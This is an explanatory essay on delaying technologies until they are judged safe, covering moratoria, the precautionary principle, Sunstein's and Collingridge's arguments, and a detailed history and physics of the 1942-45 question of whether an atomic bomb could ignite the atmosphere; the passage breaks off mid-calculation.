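# Holding back a technology until it is judged safe: the historical cases, from the atmospheric-ignition question to AI

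## What it means to hold back a technology until it is judged safe

Holding back a technology until it is judged safe means delaying a step in its development, such as an experiment, a test, a sale or a release, while someone investigates whether that step could do serious harm. Builders of powerful technologies have faced this choice several times since 1942, when physicists working toward an atomic bomb asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Similar questions came up over particle colliders, new drugs, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), experiments with dangerous viruses, heritable editing of the human genome, and mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Since 2019 they have also come up over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

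People arguing for or against a delay often cite these episodes as precedents, but the episodes differ a good deal, and in some of them nobody held anything back.

### The forms a delay takes

In the mildest form, a few people calculate whether the feared event can happen while everyone else keeps building, and work stops only if they find a real danger. The bomb project handled the atmospheric-ignition question this way, and laboratories building colliders took the same approach decades later. It is doubtful whether this counts as a delay.

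A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop to a defined kind of work, meant to last until a stated time or condition. In a voluntary moratorium, such as the one on recombinant DNA in 1974, the researchers themselves agree to stop, and little besides reputation keeps a dissenter from continuing. A pause is narrower, with one funder, laboratory or company stopping its own work, usually for a short time. When a government pauses its funding for a class of experiments, as the United States did for some virus research in 2014, the stop binds only those who take the money. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage dangerous innovations, says that public agencies' decisions can strongly influence privately funded researchers to follow.

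The law can also bar a technology until a regulator approves it, without anyone having to raise an alarm. Every new drug, for example, starts out forbidden, and the regulator approves each one separately.

Finally, a government or company can decide never to build the technology. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), calls this restraint and distinguishes it from delay. His examples range from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. In practice, a moratorium, unlike restraint, should have an exit condition, meaning something that somebody must show or do before the stop ends. If the condition is vague or impossible to meet, the people who set it may end up with restraint they did not choose.

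Any of these stops can apply to research, testing or deployment, and the right stage depends on where the harm would arise. A drug does its harm in use, so a regulator can allow laboratory work and small trials while forbidding general sale. With a modified virus, the worry is an escape from the laboratory, which a ban on sales would not prevent. Preventing it requires either containment (physical and biological barriers that keep the organism inside) or not doing the experiment. With atmospheric ignition, the feared disaster would have happened during the first full test, so any stop had to come before then.

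Research is in some ways the easiest of these to stop. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written in the mid-2010s, counts three occasions in four decades on which people had suggested that a human activity might threaten civilization or human survival: recombinant DNA, virus experiments and colliders. All three concerned research rather than products. Public funders and review panels already had some control over the work, and the scientists involved formed small networks whose members knew one another and could argue in detail. A product on the market is harder to stop because its customers and investors resist.

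### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof falls either on the developer, who must show that the technology is safe, or on the objector, who must show that it is dangerous. Whoever carries the burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a technology that nobody has used is normally inconclusive, so who carries the burden often decides the outcome before anyone has measured anything.

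European law places the burden of proof on consumers in some cases and on producers in others. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the European Union's legal portal, EUR-Lex, consumers must in most cases demonstrate that a product on the market is dangerous, unless it is a medicine, pesticide or food additive. For other goods, authorities taking precautionary action may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

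The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on developers comes from harms that took too long to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance of lung disease because it lacked scientific proof, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A second, practical argument is that the developer is best placed to produce the information, which the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener accepts while warning of overregulation. Neither argument establishes how much a developer must show. A careful company might be able to show "no appreciable risk", but nobody can show "no possible harm".

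### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and, internationally, to the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982.

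The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Because it is limited to these threats and measures and does not shift the burden of proof, it would not justify a moratorium without a further argument.

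Six years later, a group of 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators went further. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat no longer has to be serious or irreversible, the reference to cost is gone, and the proponent of the activity carries the burden of proof. The signatories wanted an open and democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives, including no action, rather than automatic bans.

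Sunstein quotes a stronger version of the precautionary principle from Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that it means preventing risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". This is nearly the same as holding a technology back until it is safe, and it shows the problem with carelessly defining when the restriction ends, since no finite set of experiments can show that a harm will never occur.

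The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein borrows, sorts the versions by what they require of a regulator:

- Nonpreclusion: uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation.
- Margin of safety: regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
- Best available technology: developers must use the best protective methods unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
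- Prohibition: developers may not proceed at all unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.

Only the last of these holds a technology back, so anyone who says that precaution demands a moratorium has to specify which definition of precaution they mean. *Precautions & nature*, a later restatement of Sunstein's argument, puts the number of definitions at twenty or more, not all compatible. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015), most experts do not think that the precautionary principle in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

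### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand certainty before they will accept any rule. He objects to the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule cannot guide decisions, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk and is therefore forbidden. The more common objection is that the rule would be ruinously expensive.

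Sunstein argues that a stop can take away benefits that would have saved lives. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them, and a regulator told only to "avoid possible harm" cannot tell which of the two to prefer. Stops can also push people toward dangerous substitutes; a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Spending money carries a risk too, since poorer people die younger. Sunstein cites, without endorsing, an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost. By that estimate, a rule costing $200 million might, in the worst case, lead to up to thirty deaths.

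Sunstein argues that people find the strong form of the precautionary principle helpful because they focus on one risk and overlook the others. They give more weight to losses from a new activity than to the benefits of allowing it, and more to vivid dangers than to less vivid ones. They also tend to think of nature as benign.

Sandin, Peterson and three colleagues defend the precautionary principle in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, arguing that it is no vaguer than other decision principles and that elaboration and practice can make it precise. Peterson has also argued, however, that a precise version conflicts with other accepted norms of rational choice. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) reports in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that others remain unpersuaded, so the question is still open.

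Another reply is that where nobody can assign probabilities, a cautious person may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call the minimax rule. Sunstein concedes that this is sometimes sensible, but says it is a separate principle that people should defend under its own name. The rule also draws resources toward the least understood dangers. Because ignorance is often temporary, gathering information is sometimes far better than responding to the worst case.

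That last point can equally support a short moratorium, if researchers use the time to learn something. Sunstein's objection defeats a general rule of forbidding whatever might do harm, but not a proposal to stop one kind of experiment for a year. The proposer can compare the losses from waiting with the expected loss from going ahead, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. A one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected loss of one life, and Sunstein himself thinks such a chance deserves extremely serious attention. To meet his objection, somebody must count the losses on both sides. The losses from waiting are large for a drug that would cure a fatal disease, and much harder to find for a physics experiment that could run next year instead.

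### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if everyone agrees on who must prove what, the question remains of when anyone could know enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, argued in 1980 that to control a technology people must know what harm it does and still be able to change it, and that these two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his explanation that too little is known about harmful consequences at the early stage to justify control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

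Many of a technology's effects appear only after it has been built into products, come into wide use and changed people's habits. By then, firms, workers and users depend on it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* shows from the record of environmental and safety regulation that the dilemma is false in its starkest form. Even a very new machine may do its damage through emissions or wastes that scientists already understand. Control still usually came late, and manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Late control works only if the environment has not suddenly collapsed or changed irreversibly in the meantime. Control is harder when no one yet knows how a technology causes harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in wide use when chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy ozone. It is also harder when one name covers many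 loosely related activities, because a rule aimed at the name catches too much or too little. The article puts synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI in that group.

Collingridge proposed keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose errors people can find and correct cheaply, which favours many small units over a few very large ones. These remedies suit harms that build up, but they offer little protection against a disaster at the first trial, because nobody could then correct the error.

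A moratorium is an attempt to extend the early period, when a technology is still easy to control, until people know enough to judge its safety. It can work only if they can learn more about the risks without going ahead. Theory, animal studies and contained experiments can sometimes provide that knowledge. But if the harm would come from how millions of people use a product, stopping all use may teach them little about it.

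### Five questions for every case

The cases are easier to compare if we ask the same questions of each: what did people fear, what stopped, who decided and on what evidence, and what ended the stop?

Each case needs an account of how the feared harm would happen, because this affects whether anyone can estimate its probability. Past experience provides a basis for estimating the chance that a known germ will escape from a known building, but not for an unknown physical process that might run out of control. Less was often stopped than a case's reputation suggests. Sometimes it was only one class of experiments or one funder's grants, and sometimes it was nothing. It also matters who decides, both because scientists, companies and regulators have different things to lose and because of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many actors can go ahead alone, so the most optimistic actor's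 judgment determines the outcome for everyone.

The evidence is usually a safety argument, a chain of theory, calculation and observation from which people conclude that something is safe enough. There is a safety consensus if the competent experts, and sometimes the public, accept that conclusion. A full consensus before the first use is rare. *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines three research alarms, and in all of them relevant experts disagreed about whether the danger deserved serious attention. Recombinant DNA research resumed under tighter laboratory rules once the expert insiders had enough confidence in it, a much lower standard than unanimity. The collider reviews and the wartime ignition calculations are famous precedents for asking whether a technology is safe, but neither involved a moratorium.

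A stop can end because somebody met the condition for lifting it, because time ran out, or because a rival went ahead. A harmless outcome doesn't prove that the decision to resume was sound. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers can check their estimates against decades of minor failures. There is no such record for a feared catastrophe that has never happened, even on a small scale. According to the same article, the people who went ahead with recombinant DNA and the colliders may have assessed the risk well or may have been lucky.

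## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the air, 1942 to 1945

In the summer of 1942 the United States had only microscopic amounts of the materials that could make an atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, California, had gathered a small group to work out how such a weapon might function. One of its members, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air around it. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert. The explosion, known as the Trinity test, did not ignite the air.

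The events in between are harder to establish than the many retellings suggest. Most of the vivid details come from men recalling the episode ten to fifty years later, and their recollections conflict. Papers from the war years are scarcer and mostly concern other subjects.

### Berkeley and Michigan, summer 1942

Teller's question came out of work on a fusion bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. A fusion bomb would get its energy from joining light nuclei, as the sun does, which happens only at enormous temperatures. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi had suggested to Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Berkeley group took up this "super" bomb in July 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight physicists who attended, among them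 Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. If a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it was natural to ask whether it could also ignite the air, which is mostly nitrogen.

*Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) prints a letter of 25 July 1942 in which Oppenheimer asked for measurements of fusion reactions with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and wanted the request to stay "secret squared". The measurements would help to build a fusion weapon, and he requested them in the same summer that his group asked whether fusion might start by accident. He summarized the Berkeley meeting in a memorandum on 20 August. The passages that historians quote from these papers concern the fusion weapon, so the account of the ignition scare rests on people's memories.

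Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the fullest recollection in a 1991 interview. Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. As Bethe told it, Teller came in one day and asked whether two nitrogen nuclei in the air might collide, turn into carbon and oxygen, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and left to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe tried to work out whether the nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller had accepted this very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he got back.

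Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, ran the Chicago laboratory that was developing reactors to make plutonium. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley to Chicago in 1942, and Compton met him at the station and drove him to a holiday house on Otsego Lake in Michigan. Bethe also dated the journey to 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, so Philip Ball is probably mistaken when he writes, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that it started from Los Alamos in July 1943.

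Accounts differ on why Oppenheimer went. Bethe described him as reporting to his superior. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes the trip as a consultation. Compton was the leading expert on how electrons and light exchange energy, which was relevant because a fireball cools by radiating. Oppenheimer may have had both reasons, but if he mainly wanted an expert's opinion, the trip is weak evidence that anyone was deciding whether to stop the project.

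Accounts also differ on what Compton and Oppenheimer agreed. Compton told the story in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). Wiescher and Langanke interpret it to mean that the two men thought further experiments were necessary to confirm that no runaway reaction would occur. Ball writes that they feared German scientists were pursuing their own bomb and saw no option but to press ahead while trying to quantify the risk. The story did not include a numerical limit on the acceptable risk until 1959.

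In a 1982 interview that Ball quotes, Bethe said of the ignition idea that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to make the journey. Compton evidently remembered a more serious matter. Bethe's explanation was that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculation, or the better one that Konopinski did later, so the idea went on "spooking in his mind". This is plausible, but Bethe was an old man recalling an argument he had won, and he thought Compton had talked to the press in 1947 or 1948, about eleven years too early.

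### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

After Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, Teller put Konopinski to work on the problem there. The nearest thing to a record of this work is the laboratory's official history, Hawkins, Truslow and Smith's *Manhattan District History* (1961). David Hawkins wrote its first volume in 1946 and 1947. In a survey of what the physicists knew when the laboratory began, he wrote that the possibility of a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the earth's crust had received "the most careful attention" early in the project, and that calculation had ruled it out.

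Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote up their results in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, mentions an unpublished report from that year, numbered LA-001, but he knows of it only from a reference. He finds the number suspiciously close to LA-1, which belongs to the *Los Alamos Primer*, the laboratory's introductory course on the bomb. Bethe recalled "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and a colleague but gave no dates.

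The report that people usually cite, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) places it some six months before the test, a common mistake that makes it look like the document that cleared the test. Wellerstein thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar to the report's but cannot tell whether it was the same. Hawkins does not settle the matter, because he was writing in the same months as Konopinski, Teller and Marvin or just after them, and may have taken his figures from their report.

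Whatever Konopinski had written by 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists therefore could not call ignition impossible. Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that helped show how fast a fireball would lose energy, but nobody could measure the fusion itself until Oak Ridge had a new accelerator in the early 1950s. Bethe (1946) argued that well-tested theory made up for the missing measurements. Still, if Compton and Oppenheimer agreed at the lake that experiments were necessary, the project tested its bomb without doing the most relevant ones.

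By July 1945 the idea had become a joke, and the bets reported from that time were not estimates of the odds. Bethe recalled that Fermi, who did not believe in the danger, proposed a bet on whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere, to relieve the tension. Bethe thought a few people might have taken it. Wellerstein gives another form of the bet, on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. Time magazine reported that an unnamed "distinguished scientist" offered ten to one that the bomb would start a chain reaction in the air.

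James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard who helped oversee the project for the government, had expected a quick flash, but white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. In an account that Wellerstein quotes, Conant wrote that he at once thought something had gone wrong, and for a moment believed the bomb had set off the reaction in the air that people at the site had "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". Horgan asked Bethe whether he had thought the same, and Bethe said no. He had been worrying that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would not work and that the bomb would fizzle.

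On 31 October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that he saw "not the remotest possibility" that the super bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists had then been relying on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein, who prints the letter, warns that Teller had a rhetorical reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty, since it made his present certainty look stronger. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with Bethe's recollection that everything was "absolutely clear" before Trinity. Teller had raised the question and worked on the answer, and he wrote the letter only three and a half months after the test.

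### Whether anything stopped, and who knew

No part of the project seems to have stopped, since the accounts of the scare mention no halted experiment or postponed test. A halt in 1942 would also have affected little. Hawkins wrote that when the laboratory started, explosive amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium were about two years away. A few theorists could check for ignition without delaying everyone else's work on the bomb.

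Once the material was ready, Hawkins wrote, "every month's delay had to be counted as a loss to the war". Anyone who found a flaw in the calculation as late as June 1945 would have had to argue for a delay against that pressure. Apparently no one found one, so nobody knows whether the project would have stopped.

In 1942 the people who knew of the question were the Berkeley group and Compton. By the morning of the test they included Fermi, Conant and enough others for a joke about it to circulate. Neither Bethe in his interview nor Hawkins in his passage on ignition mentions anyone telling the President or the Secretary of War. According to a reader's comment on Wellerstein's post, Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear-war planner, says in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no historical evidence that the scientists ever took the matter to civilian authorities, and that they presumably decided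 among themselves that the risk was acceptable.

At least one senior government administrator, Conant, knew before the test of the fear that the bomb might ignite the air. He was a civilian with government responsibilities, but also a scientist and an insider. There is no sign that any elected leader knew, though a missing record does not prove that nobody told them. Teller's letter to Fermi survives in the files of the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, but by then the war was over.

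In Germany, the head of government did hear of a danger like this. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty, or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave no final answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Speer as writing that Hitler "was plainly not delighted" at the prospect of the earth under his rule becoming "a glowing star". Hitler also sometimes joked that the scientists might some day set the globe on fire.

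Speer asked about fission continuing without limit, which is a different process from fusion in the air. Ball remarks that Speer and Hitler understood almost nothing of the science. He rejects the later claim that Hitler turned down the bomb out of this fear, explaining that the German physicists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets. Inside Science also attributes the decision to logistics. On this evidence, telling a political leader about the risk did not by itself lead to a more informed decision.

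### Three in a million

The best-known number comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck. In 1959 she published "The bomb – the end of the world?" in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. He explained Oppenheimer's fear that a bomb might set off the hydrogen in seawater and the nitrogen in the air, and said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Towards the end of the article, Buck wrote, paraphrasing Compton rather than quoting him, that he would not have proceeded if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been above about three in one million. According to her account, the chance came out slightly lower, and the project continued.

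There are good reasons to doubt that this happened. The surviving calculations compare the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, which gives a safety margin, not a probability. Bethe said that Compton never saw the wartime calculations. If so, Compton can hardly have checked them against a limit. Ball notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat the memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Neither Ball nor Wiescher and Langanke report any such limit from the memoir.

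Adrian Kent, however, points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) that if Buck had misunderstood, Compton could easily have disclaimed the statement. This is a fair point, but Compton's silence about an article in a Sunday supplement is weak evidence that the project used a decision rule that first appeared in print seventeen years after the decision. Compton may have mentioned a number to convey how small a risk he would have tolerated, and Buck may have turned it into a test that the project passed. This is a guess, but it would explain both the figure and the lack of any calculation behind it.

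Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, brought Buck's figure of three in a million to scientific readers when he cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. "The Ultimate Catastrophe" warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. According to Wellerstein, Dudley mainly wanted someone to run the calculation again on a modern computer.

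Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that the probability Dudley quoted had never existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones. Dudley then conceded some points and shifted his emphasis to hydrogen in the ocean. The editor of the *Bulletin* ended the correspondence, explaining, as quoted by Inside Science, that another answer from Bethe might set off "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain". He added that Bethe was right about the oceans.

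Dudley got his recalculation from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, after the federal energy research agency asked it about the article. The laboratory's director, Batzel, replied on 23 December 1975 in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). He wrote that his staff had reexamined the problem with modern tools and had found a sustained reaction in the air or the sea "completely impossible". He also listed the 1946 report as declassified on 2 February 1973. Wiescher and Langanke date the declassification to 1979, which must be wrong, since Batzel was writing in 1975.

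A variant of the number, one in three million, also circulates, and it makes the risk nine times smaller than three in a million. The addendum to Horgan's interview uses it to summarize what Compton told Buck. But Buck's article, as quoted by Inside Science, gives three in one million, and Dudley and Bethe both used that figure in their exchange. The variant seems to come from swapping the one and the three.

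The public had heard of the fear before Buck's article, although Ball writes that it was little known until then. In March 1946 Bethe opened a piece in the *Bulletin* by noting "much public discussion" of whether atomic bombs could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere.

### Checking first, or a few insiders in a race

The episode can be read as a model of checking before acting. A member of the team raised the worst outcome he could think of, and the team's leader took it seriously enough to travel halfway across the country. Bethe tested the idea at once, and Konopinski examined it more thoroughly before any bomb had been built. In a 1946 article, written before the Navy's bomb tests in the Pacific, Bethe wrote that scientists must examine the possible dangers of a bomb test in great detail before carrying it out, and that any improved bomb would need a fresh examination of its particular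 features.

A less flattering reading is that a few people in a race accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else. They were judging a weapon they were building themselves, and secrecy kept out anyone who might have questioned them. In March 1946, when the Navy was planning an underwater explosion, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high-pressure physics, complained to Bethe. He admitted his ignorance of nuclear physics, but said that to someone outside the field, the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe appears exceedingly weak." He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if people later learned that the case for safety had been flimsy. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, and Wellerstein wonders whether it prompted the report of that August.

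The record supports the favourable reading on the physics, since the check came early and later calculations have upheld Bethe's first estimate. There is much less evidence that anyone made a considered decision to go ahead. None of the wartime papers that these histories quote sets a condition the calculation had to meet, or names a person who would call off the test if it didn't. Bethe and Teller later disagreed about how sure they had been. The only risk limit that anyone has attributed to the project comes from Compton, as reported by Buck, and Compton apparently never saw the work.

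The answer favoured going ahead so strongly that the project did not need a procedure for deciding whether to proceed. If Bethe had found only a narrow margin, Oppenheimer, Compton and Groves would probably have had to choose, in secret and in the middle of a war, between waiting and testing. Compton later said which he would have chosen, but the choice did not arise in 1942.

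## The calculation that ruled out ignition

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, is the fullest surviving version of the argument against ignition. It starts from the condition that nuclear burning could spread through air only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Otherwise the region would cool and the reaction would die out, just as a fire stops spreading along a log when the wood beside the flames loses heat faster than they supply it.

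Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first calculated the energy gain and loss over a wide range of temperatures, setting aside whether a bomb could produce them. Then they worked out how much air a bomb would have to heat.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". If the reaction fails even under assumptions that make it easier than it really is, the missing measurement matters much less. This works only if the assumptions really are pessimistic, and it covers only the processes somebody thought to include.

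### How much energy fusion could supply

Air is about four-fifths nitrogen. Most of the rest is oxygen, whose nuclei are more stable and would yield little energy, so the calculation dealt mainly with collisions between two nitrogen nuclei.

Nuclei repel one another because they all carry positive charge. Batzel estimated that two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.6 MeV of energy to get close enough to fuse. An MeV is a million electronvolts, a large amount for a single particle, since chemical burning releases only a few electronvolts per atom. Physicists also use the unit for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

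When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form several different products. One outcome is magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 MeV by the report's figures. Another is carbon and oxygen, the outcome Bethe remembered Teller describing, which releases only about 10.5 MeV. Forming a single silicon nucleus would release more energy than either, but this happens rarely, and the energy leaves as gamma rays that would not help keep the reaction going. The report's calculation treats every fusion as releasing 17.7 MeV.

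They also needed to know how often fusion would happen. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area one nucleus presents to another, and measure it in barns. A barn is a trillionth of a trillionth of a square centimetre. They estimated about 2 barns from the size of the nuclei, which amounts to assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. The cross sections already measured for neutrons and alpha particles reacting with nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

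Nuclei with too little energy to overcome their repulsion can still fuse occasionally, by quantum tunneling through the barrier. The physicist George Gamow had worked out the probability, which falls steeply as the energy drops. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives two versions of the calculation. One keeps the cross section at 2 barns at every energy, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. The other reduces it by Gamow's factor below the barrier. The two versions agree at very high temperatures, where most collisions have enough energy to overcome the barrier anyway.

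To get a rate for the whole gas, they averaged over the range of speeds that nuclei have at a given temperature. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Gamow and Teller had first used this method in 1938, to calculate how fast stars burn. The energy gained per second by each nitrogen nucleus is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \overline{\sigma v}\, Q$$

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *σ* the cross section, *v* the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* the energy released per fusion. The bar means an average, and the half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

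At a temperature of 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 19,000 kilometres per second. Ordinary air has about 4 × 10¹⁹ of these nuclei per cubic centimetre. With a cross section of 2 barns, a nucleus would fuse after about seven millionths of a second on average, and fusion would release about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers whether other reactions could add much to nitrogen fusion. Hydrogen is normally scarce in air, but the paper notes that a bomb over the ocean might change that by raising clouds of steam. It estimates that a hydrogen nucleus striking nitrogen would have a cross section of at most about 1 barn. The fragments of one fusion might also strike fresh nitrogen and react again. The paper concludes that neither process would add significantly to what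 it had already allowed for nitrogen fusion.

### How the hot air would lose it

At these temperatures, electrons move freely among the nuclei instead of staying bound to atoms. An electron that swerves as it passes a nucleus gives off an X-ray. This radiation is called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry energy out of the hot region.

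The nuclei exchange energy with each other faster than with the electrons, which are thousands of times lighter. The electrons therefore stay much cooler, well below 1 MeV when the nuclei are at 10 MeV. To find the loss, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it. They assumed that all the fusion energy went to the nuclei first. This assumption is also pessimistic, because any energy that went straight to the electrons would escape sooner.

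A large enough fireball traps its own X-rays. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque 16 milliseconds after ignition. According to the 1946 report, trapping the radiation still would not let the reaction sustain itself, because the reaction would then have to heat the radiation as well as the air. Filling a volume with radiation at such temperatures takes vastly more energy than fusion could provide.

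Batzel later calculated that even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, the air and its trapped radiation would settle at a temperature below 0.0015 MeV, or about 17 million degrees, which is thousands of times too cold for ignition. Over 99 per cent of the energy would be in the radiation. This result does not depend on the unmeasured cross section, because the total energy available is the same however fast the nitrogen burns.

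### The safety factor

The report's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. Hot air cools if the factor is above 1 and heats itself if it is below 1. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but drops quickly as the temperature rises. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reprints the report's abstract, which gives the lowest value as about 1.6, "just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". At that temperature, the air would lose about 2.1 million MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus and gain about 1.3 million.

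The abstract calls this fall in the safety factor "disquieting", and 1.6 looks uncomfortably close to 1. That figure applies to air already hotter than 100 billion degrees. At any temperature the bomb could produce, the margin was enormously larger, so the Trinity test did not come within a factor of 1.6 of igniting the air.

Still, the result at the highest temperatures depended heavily on the assumed cross section. Because the gain is proportional to the cross section, a true value of about 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have eliminated the margin. The paper called better experimental knowledge of the cross section desirable, even though temperatures near 10 MeV seemed hardly possible.

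A simple energy count gives some further reassurance. At 10 MeV, the temperature at which the safety factor is lowest, each nucleus in a gas carries 15 MeV on average. Fusion releases 17.7 MeV for every two nuclei, or less than 9 MeV each. Burning air therefore could not heat an equal amount of fresh air to that temperature, even if none of the energy escaped, and the bomb would have to supply the difference.

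### Heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius

A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air at once. In a small volume, the fast particles from each fusion would fly out into the cold air and carry their energy away. Alpha particles travel the farthest, an estimated 57 metres or so for those from nitrogen fusion, so a sphere with that radius was taken as the smallest that could keep most of its energy.

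The energy needed to heat such a sphere to 10 MeV is easy to estimate:

- A sphere 57 metres in radius has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains roughly 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei and 2 × 10³² electrons.
- The nuclei need 15 MeV each, or about 4.7 × 10³² MeV altogether. The cooler but more numerous electrons need about another 2 × 10³² MeV, which brings the total to around 7 × 10³² MeV.
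- A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits. This is equivalent to about 19,000 tons of TNT.
- Dividing the total by the energy per kilogram gives about 1.4 million kilograms of fuel.

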